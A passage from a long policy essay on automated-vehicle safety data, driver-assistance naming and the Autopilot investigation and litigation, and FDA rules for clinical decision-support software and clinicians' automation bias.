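| Airbag deployment, two vehicles at an intersection | 91% lower | 76% to 98% lower |
| Serious injury or death, all crashes | 85% lower | 39% to 99% lower |

The last interval is wide because it is based on two Waymo crashes, compared with about 13 expected for human drivers. Even the smallest reduction in that range is a large improvement. The study covers too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths alone. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had less than one death over this distance.

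For all injury crashes, Waymo's rate was about 80% lower than the human rate. The researchers had raised the human rate because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 71% lower ($1 - 0.20/0.68$). Waymo has kept updating the comparison on its website. By September 2025, the comparison covered 127 million miles and showed reductions of about the same size.

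A second study, by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), looked at insurance claims, which largely reflect who was at fault. It found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. Waymo has an interest in the results of both studies, but Swiss Re has paid claims on human drivers for decades and has less reason to favor Waymo.

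These results are strong for one company on the streets where it has driven. They don't cover Tesla or Zoox, and the main study left out freeways, so it could not rule out problems there. Claims Journal reports that Waymo has since had to suspend its freeway service and recall thousands of vehicles because they drove through construction zones at speed.

Cruise also reported good results, announcing in September 2023 that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. The comparison may well have been right. The car that dragged the pedestrian a few days later hadn't caused the first collision, and the dragging, its worst failure, came after the kind of event that crash statistics count.

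### Fire engines and school buses

The problems that troubled regulators most in 2026 hardly appear in crash data. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station delays the crew without hitting anyone. One that passes a school bus while children are getting off usually does no harm, but it could hit a child who runs into the road.

In July the Department of Transportation warned companies that a driverless car that can't safely interact with first responders "is a danger to the general public," according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Morrison pointed out that crews arriving at an emergency don't bring extra people to move a stuck car. By then, robotaxis in San Francisco had stalled during a blackout and added to traffic jams on July 4, DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. That month Representative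 Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for how the cars behave around emergencies, ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports.

The blackout shows a risk that per-mile averages hide. Human drivers judge a dark traffic light separately, and a few will get it wrong, but cars running the same software may all stop at once. A fleet can therefore block a city's streets for an hour and still have an excellent record for the year. Similarly, after one Waymo car drove into floodwater in Texas in April, the company recalled about 3,500 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). But a software fix also reaches every car, which is impossible with human drivers.

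A correction doesn't always work the first time. The Austin school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped buses in the fall of 2025, and recorded more after Waymo updated its software that November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and says Waymo refused.

### Riders and everyone else

People can try a driverless car on a short trip and go back to human drivers if they don't like it. But in the American Automobile Association's survey of early 2025, 61% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and only 13% would trust one.

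The same survey suggests that accidents sometimes change these opinions. The share of fearful drivers rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% a few weeks after Herzberg's death, but it barely changed after the Cruise accident, from 68% in early 2023 to 66% in early 2024. GrowSF, a San Francisco political group friendly to the technology, found that support for robotaxis among the city's voters rose from 44% in September 2023, just before the accident, to about two thirds in July 2025. The long freeze that would defeat RAND's case for early release didn't happen. One possible reason is that the state removed the company that had misled it, while Waymo kept operating. Both surveys predate the problems of 2026.

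Riders' trust is a poor measure of safety, however, even when it comes from experience. Suppose human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles. Someone who takes 500 robotaxi rides of five miles each covers 2,500 miles, over which an equally safe car would average 0.01 injury crashes. A car ten times as dangerous would average 0.1, and the rider would still have about a 90% chance of completing all 500 trips without an injury crash. Riders can tell from their own trips whether the car is smooth, polite and on time, but they can hardly tell whether it is safe, so they depend on published data as much as anyone does.

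Unlike riders, cyclists and pedestrians can't opt out of driverless cars by canceling a trip. This isn't a decisive objection to the cars, because nobody consents to sharing the road with drunk drivers either. Pedestrians also gain a great deal if Waymo's figures hold up, since the 2025 study found about 92% fewer crashes that injured them. But people outside the car can respond to an unsafe one only by asking a city, a state or Congress to restrict it. Cities have made this case to NHTSA, for instance in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), a letter from NACTO, an association of city transportation officials. Preemption would take away some of the ways bystanders can respond while leaving riders' choices unchanged.

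Bystanders may also come to rely on the cars without having chosen to. A pedestrian who notices that robotaxis always yield may start stepping out in front of them. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reported that in October NHTSA proposed specifications for lights on automated vehicles, including cyan ones. Such a light would help a pedestrian tell that no human is driving, but it would look the same on a car that has driven 100 million miles as on one that went into service last week.

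## Driver assistance sold under names that suggest autonomy

NHTSA proposed its cyan lights for cars that drive themselves, but many more cars only help their drivers. The driver, who has to supervise such a car, is also the person most likely to misjudge it. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research group that American car insurers fund. These Level 2 systems steer within the lane and keep a set distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises.

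As a system improves, its driver gets less practice at taking over, and the first section's arithmetic showed how a small loss of attention can cancel a large gain in reliability. Rare failures are also hard to learn about from experience. Suppose a system needs the driver to take over once every 5,000 miles on average, and each driver covers 1,000 miles a month with it. About 82% of drivers would see no failure in the first month. About 55% would see none in the first three months, and their experience would teach them that the car never needs them.

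### What people think a name allows

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported a 2018 IIHS telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two names, chosen at random from those of five Level 2 systems: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). They didn't mention the brands or explain what the systems did.

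*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) found that 48% of respondents asked about the name Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other driver-assistance names. Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. About 800 people answered for each name, so the margin of error is roughly 3.5 percentage points, and the 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

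Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent its owners' perceptions. The objection is fair, since Teoh notes that few respondents had driven a car with such a system. Some may also have based their answers on news stories about the most famous of the five names. But the survey still measures what shoppers might expect before buying a car.

It also suggests that a new name would only partly help. Even if people viewed Autopilot as they do the next name on the list, up to a third would still consider hands-free driving safe. That belief would sometimes be right for Super Cruise, because Cadillac lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead.

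IIHS later surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used partial automation (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*). Among Cadillac users, 53% were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla users and 12% of Nissan and Infiniti users. Cadillac's system lets drivers do more than Tesla's even though its name suggests less autonomy, so what a system allows may shape drivers' beliefs about it more than its name does.

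### What a month of use does

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and recorded their hand and phone use. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* reports that the longer the volunteers used Volvo's Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone, compared with driving unaided. By the end of the month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2020).

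Pilot Assist combines adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with automatic steering. Drivers who used only the cruise control were no more likely than unaided drivers to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Having to steer presumably kept them involved. The automatic steering seems to have made drivers more likely to let go of the wheel, and the word "assist" in the name did not prevent this.

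*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* repeated the trial using 29 drivers in three groups. It again found more distraction or hands-free driving with Pilot Assist than without it in the later weeks, but the pattern differed between groups. One group didn't get worse over the month because its drivers were already distracted more than 30% of the time, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

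In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Electronics360 reports. The car reminded them to pay attention if it didn't sense their hands on the wheel, and many quickly learned how long they had before each reminder. David Harkey, who heads IIHS, said that drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

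The trials used small groups of volunteers and measured distraction rather than crashes. However, people who know a camera is recording them probably behave better than usual, so the trials may understate the problem.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Distracted drivers might still be safer overall if the system prevented enough mistakes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) looked for this benefit in police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. It compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only emergency features, such as automatic braking. It counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation could prevent, on the highways where people mostly use it.

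Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those that also had ProPilot Assist had 62% fewer. Something other than the automation must have caused at least part of that extra reduction, because Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch the system on. Headlights may be one cause, since Rogues with ProPilot Assist were more likely to have good ones and the gap was widest after dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to crashes in which a car left its lane.

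The records list which cars had the system, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. The cars are also old now, and newer systems could be better. One study in Cicchino's review of earlier work found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

The absence of a measured benefit weakens the case for hurrying these systems to market, though it isn't proof of harm. RAND's argument for early release depends on cars that already save lives when they go on sale. Harkey compares partial automation to power windows and heated seats, and delaying features like those doesn't cause deaths.

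### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014. In 2016 a Model S on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation without seeking a recall, though it criticized Tesla's marketing of the system, according to AgriNews (2023).

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation, prompted by eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles. Its staff reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half because the data were poor, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot had played no part. The agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

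| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla drove into something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 |
| The driver moved the wheel, switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, and left the road | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. Investigators could determine when the hazard became visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). At 70 mph, a car covers more than 500 feet in that time, which is normally enough to stop. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second before impact or not at all.

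These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, the car resisted and then switched off automatic steering, whereas the other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much.

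NHTSA's investigation does not show that Teslas crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Nobody could reliably compare the two rates, because Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to police involve airbags. Tesla has published figures showing fewer crashes per mile on Autopilot, but Cicchino cites an analysis that adjusted for how much of the driving was on freeways, which are safer anyway, and found a smaller difference than Tesla had reported. NHTSA based its finding on a pattern of avoidable crashes that came from a kind of misuse Tesla could have foreseen, which did not require a crash rate.

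### The recall and what followed

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in October 2023. On December 5, Tesla decided to recall all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the US. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company did so "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, while "not concurring with the agency's analysis." The report also emphasizes that the driver is the operator and must keep both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road.

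New cars had the revised software two days later, and existing cars began receiving it over the internet within about a week. The engineering was quick, but the decision came more than two years after the investigation began and more than seven years after the Florida death.

The new software made warnings larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended the feature for a week if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the new software.

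NHTSA's follow-up letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), describes a software change meant to prevent crashes like the 111 in which drivers had unknowingly switched off automatic steering. Owners of existing cars had to turn the change on in a menu, and they could turn it off again while driving. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

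By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure how many drivers are watching the road.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also works on city streets but still needs supervision. In March 2026, after 17 months, the agency moved its investigation of crashes in poor visibility to a second stage, which covers 3.2 million cars. The case involves nine crashes, one of them fatal, Electrek reports.

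The public record of crashes involving driver assistance is patchy. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes heavily incomplete federal filings, with redactions that limit what outsiders can learn. Even when the system is engaged, it isn't always the cause of the crash. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

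### The Key Largo verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

McGee, the driver, settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla argued McGee was entirely to blame. Tesla pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

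Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Compensation depends on each party's share of the fault, while punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so a jury can blame the driver for most of a crash and still punish the carmaker heavily.

Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own compensatory damages, which would cut its total bill to $172 million, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times all the compensatory damages, including McGee's share, or about $387 million, which would leave the jury's figure unchanged.

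Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Tesla also objected to evidence about other crashes and denied that it had shown reckless disregard for life, according to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

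The judge had earlier sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the company had assured the plaintiffs that the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved them. This supports Horvath's argument that lawsuits are valuable partly because they force companies to disclose what they know.

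On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla's appeal, asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day and listed the case as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, also filed a brief. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

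Florida Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026. If such a law had been in force in 2019, Benavides's family might have recovered little or nothing from Tesla, even though a jury found the company partly responsible.

### California's case about two names

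California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies that make or sell cars in the state, and it can suspend a license for misleading advertising. It began looking into Tesla's marketing in 2021. At the time, Tesla's website described "Full Self-Driving Capability" as able to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat," which no Tesla on sale could do.

The DMV says it filed its accusations in November 2023. In June 2024, an administrative judge refused Tesla's request to dismiss them, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The hearing took place in July 2025, and the judge proposed a decision that November. The judge found that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and called "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously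 false and counterfactual."

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)."

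On February 17, 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Tesla had discontinued Autopilot as a separate product across the US and Canada in January, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. Customers who want the car to steer now have more reason to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), at $99 a month. The DMV's action removed one misleading name but may have led some drivers to a product whose name suggests even more autonomy, despite the "(Supervised)" at the end.

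Tesla complied with the order but also sued, asking a Los Angeles court to cancel it. The company says the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It argues that the DMV never proved that customers were confused about whether the cars needed a human driver. This is its strongest argument, because a judge could find a name misleading even if it hadn't misled buyers who read the warnings.

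However, a poll presented by Tesla's own expert found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but that share is about what one would expect from the IIHS surveys.

Buyers are pursuing a separate federal class action over Full Self-Driving. Tesla has asked an appeals court to break up the class, arguing that there is no proof every member saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

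### What policy contributed

No American law gave Tesla a liability shield, a safe harbor or a certificate for Autopilot. Drivers' trust came from the company's marketing and from the car's good performance on ordinary days. The case therefore shows that overreliance can develop without legal protection, but it can't show that such protection causes overreliance. It also shows how slow the legal response can be.

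American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no official had to approve Autopilot before Tesla sold it. NHTSA had no standard for how a driver-assistance system should monitor its driver, and product names still need no federal approval. The agency could act only after finding a defect, which meant gathering evidence from crashes first.

Premarket approval would not necessarily have caught the problem. The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX before it entered service but missed a false assumption about how pilots would react. A track test of Autopilot with professional drivers might likewise have missed how ordinary drivers would behave. A useful test would have put ordinary drivers in the car for several weeks and checked whether they still looked at the road. IIHS learned a lot by studying ten people driving a Volvo for four weeks, so requiring such a test would cost a carmaker very little.

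Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 and had not objected. This is a weak excuse for a misleading name but a reasonable complaint about the regulator. Buyers may also have assumed that a name used for a decade had passed some official check. Years of silence from a regulator can build trust much as an approval would, even if no one has examined the product.

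Since 2021, a federal order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The order clearly helped the Autopilot investigation, since 510 of the 956 crashes it examined came from these reports. The SELF DRIVE Act would replace the order.

### Rules about the words themselves

California had to prove that Tesla's wording was misleading, which took more than four years. Britain and China have tried to decide in advance which words a company may use.

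Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offenses. The government can reserve words and symbols for vehicles it has authorized as self-driving, and a company that uses them to market any other vehicle commits the first offense. The second covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, whatever words it uses. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

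The second offense matters because companies can easily get around a list of reserved words. Reserving "self-driving" would plainly cover "Full Self-Driving," but it might not cover "Autopilot." The first offense is much easier to prove, because a prosecutor would need to show only that the company used a reserved word and that the vehicle had no authorization, not that buyers were confused. The first offense also ties the word to evidence, because a maker must show that a car is self-driving before calling it that.

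The Act became law in May 2024, but the reserved words depend on further regulations. The government consulted on them in the summer of 2025 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, it is too early to look for an effect on drivers.

China moved faster. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a roadside barrier seconds after its driver took over from the driver-assistance system, and three university students died. The following month the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in about 60 car industry representatives and told them not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving," but to describe it as combined driver assistance. It also restricted testing new software versions on customers' cars.

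Chinese carmakers changed their wording within weeks, and Xiaomi replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" on its order pages. California got a much slower response, though Chinese carmakers have less room than Tesla to argue with their regulator. The change shows that a ministry can alter advertisements, but not that drivers pay more attention as a result. Crash figures alone would not show that, because the ministry tightened its rules on software testing at the same time.

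In September 2025 the ministry went beyond regulating wording and proposed a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance, which would include requirements for monitoring the driver and apply to the first cars from 2027. The Volvo trials suggest that this standard matters more than the rules on wording. A modest name can correct a buyer's expectations on the first day, but by the fourth week the drivers in those trials had learned from using the car how little supervision it seemed to need.

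## Medical software: lighter review and clinicians' reliance

Doctors supervise software too, and US law depends on them to do it. A program that suggests a diagnosis or a drug can reach hospitals without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a clinician can check the reasoning behind its advice. But clinicians may not check it, just as the Volvo drivers stopped watching the road.

### How medical software reaches the market

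Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A high-risk device, such as an implanted defibrillator, needs full premarket approval, as the catheter in the *Riegel* case did.

Most other devices that need review go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For software, this often means running the program on stored scans and comparing its answers with those of experts or of the older program. Small differences can add up over successive comparisons. Suppose each new program could miss one more tumor in a hundred than the one before it and still count as equivalent. The fifth program after the original could then miss five more in a hundred than the original did, though no reviewer ever saw a drop of more than one. If a low- or moderate-risk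 device has no earlier device to resemble, the maker can use a separate route called De Novo. Later makers can then cite that device in their own 510(k) applications.

The third possibility is that the software isn't legally a device. Some "clinical decision support" software, which gives health professionals advice about patients, falls into this category because Congress excluded it from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA has no authority over its release.

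The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* reports that 1,553 of these went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and only 21 through full approval. Radiology has the most devices, and Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) attributes this to how well deep learning suits images.

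Exempt software isn't on the list because its makers don't have to tell the FDA it exists, and nobody has a reliable count of it.

### How much testing the listed devices have had

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Lunde searched trial registries and medical journals for every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrolls patients and follows them from then on. Twelve had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been studied for their effect on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

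These figures are low partly because Lunde counted a demanding kind of evidence, and a search like this can also miss a trial that doesn't name the product. RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals, reported on a study in which Siontis and colleagues instead read the FDA's public summaries of 903 devices. About 56% of the summaries described some test of clinical performance, and 24% stated that the maker had done none. Only about 8% of the tested devices had a prospective test, and about 2% had a randomized one. Most of the tests therefore showed that a device could read old data correctly, but not what happens when a busy doctor uses it.

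Weak testing seems to be associated with early recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and they mainly involved devices with no reported clinical validation.

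Trials that catch faults before release would produce this pattern, but the study can't establish that this is the cause. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps only because their products are in more hospitals and they have staff who look for faults. A device may have no recalls because it is good or because few people use it.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

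Congress set four conditions for the decision-support exemption. The software must not analyze medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory tests. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional (the recommendation test). Finally, the maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so as not to "rely primarily" on it (the review test). The statute doesn't require evidence that clinicians actually do this review.

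The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in a nonbinding guidance document, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In the 2022 version, the agency took a strict view of the recommendation test. A program could offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but a program that gave a single specific answer was a device. The reason was automation bias, as the FDA thought a user was "more likely to accept a single output as correct" and to ignore other information. It also treated programs that gave risk scores for a disease, or were meant for urgent decisions, as devices.

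The FDA replaced that document on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new one on January 29. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that gives one specific answer still fails the recommendation test. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the law against it. This is enforcement discretion, so the program is still a device.

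| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Regulated device | Still a device, but tolerated if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | Regulated device | Some scores tolerated on the same terms |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the recommendation test and the review test | Time pressure counts only under the review test |
| Automation bias | A reason to regulate single answers and urgent uses | A reason to regulate urgent or highly automated uses |
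| What the maker should explain | The program's logic or methods | Its general approach, in detail suited to the user |

One program that the FDA tolerates without review recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. It would need review if it also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Another predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would need review if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, because the doctor might have no time to question the prediction.

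The FDA moved most of its discussion of automation bias to the review test, though two law firms told clients it had been removed. The agency did remove the claim that a single answer makes the bias more likely, which was the main reason for regulating programs that give only one. It kept the claim that urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the FDA still cites only one paper on automation bias, from a 2004 aeronautics conference.

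The new tolerance is also somewhat circular. The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so the developer has to decide whether a case has only one good answer. If the antibiotic program recommends the wrong drug, a better option existed, so the program arguably fell outside the policy in that case. But the doctor and the FDA could find this out only afterwards.

At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that a program built on a large language model may pass the review test if it lets the professional sufficiently review the basis for its advice. They didn't recommend specific usability tests to demonstrate this, though the agency may ask for such tests if it doubts a product. They also softened the 24-hour example by saying that a warning about harm within a day doesn't always fail. In August, the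 FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

### Lawyers disagree about how much this matters

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, presented the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the guidance and a similar loosening for wearable devices a "significant shift". Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds "major interpretive changes" to the recommendation test. The firm adds that opponents might be able to challenge the guidance in court because the FDA didn't take public comment first, as changes this large would normally require.

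By contrast, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift", because most of the old policy remains and the guidance hardly mentions AI. Cooley thinks the guidance falls short of a "sea change". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, agree that moving the discussion of time pressure changes nothing in practice, because urgent software already failed the recommendation test and so was a regulated device. They are more worried about risk scores and likely diagnoses from programs that lack proper validation, and they ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

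These lawyers all advise companies, and they mostly agree on the facts. The statute hasn't changed, and software that reads scans, which makes up most of the FDA's list, still needs clearance. The change is large mainly for makers of risk scores or single-answer programs that work from patient records. They needed the FDA's permission in 2022 and now often don't.

When software is sold without a 510(k) clearance, patients may lose little clinical evidence, because clearance often involved no prospective trial. They probably lose more after the product is on sale, when the injury and malfunction reports that help to prompt recalls and lawsuits may stop. The FDA says it won't enforce the device law's requirements against programs it tolerates. It can withdraw that tolerance at any time, and the health secretary can bring even exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely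 to cause serious harm, but someone has to notice the harm first.

### Whether clinicians check

The exemption makes sense if clinicians catch the software's mistakes. Let $r$ be the share of cases in which the software is right, $h$ the clinician's accuracy in those cases, and $w$ the clinician's accuracy when the software is wrong. The clinician's overall accuracy is

$$A = r\,h + (1 - r)\,w.$$

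If clinicians checked perfectly, $w$ would equal $h$, and the quality of the software would not affect $A$. The further $w$ falls below $h$, the more the patient depends on $r$, which lighter review leaves unmeasured.

Several experiments have compared clinicians' accuracy when software is right and when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to about 46%.

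With those figures, if the software's accuracy dropped from 95% to 75%, an inexperienced reader's accuracy would drop from 77% to 65%, and a very experienced reader's from 80% to 73%. Experience reduces the loss, but even a very experienced reader's accuracy would drop by more than a third as much as the software's.

Clinicians can benefit greatly from AI and still show automation bias. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), a crossover study by Wang, Ding and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in scans of 200 knees, with and without AI help. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

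Clinicians made far fewer mistakes with the AI, even though it misled them into 45.5% of those that remained. If every clinician read all 200 knees, each round had 8,000 readings, and mistakes fell from about 1,000 without the AI to about 290 with it. About 130 of those 290 came from being misled. A hospital would gladly accept that trade, but it would be a bad one with a weaker program, because the same habit of agreeing with the AI would cause more errors and correct fewer. Wang and colleagues also estimated that hiding the AI's answer in the cases where it was most likely to mislead would have cut automation bias by about 42%.

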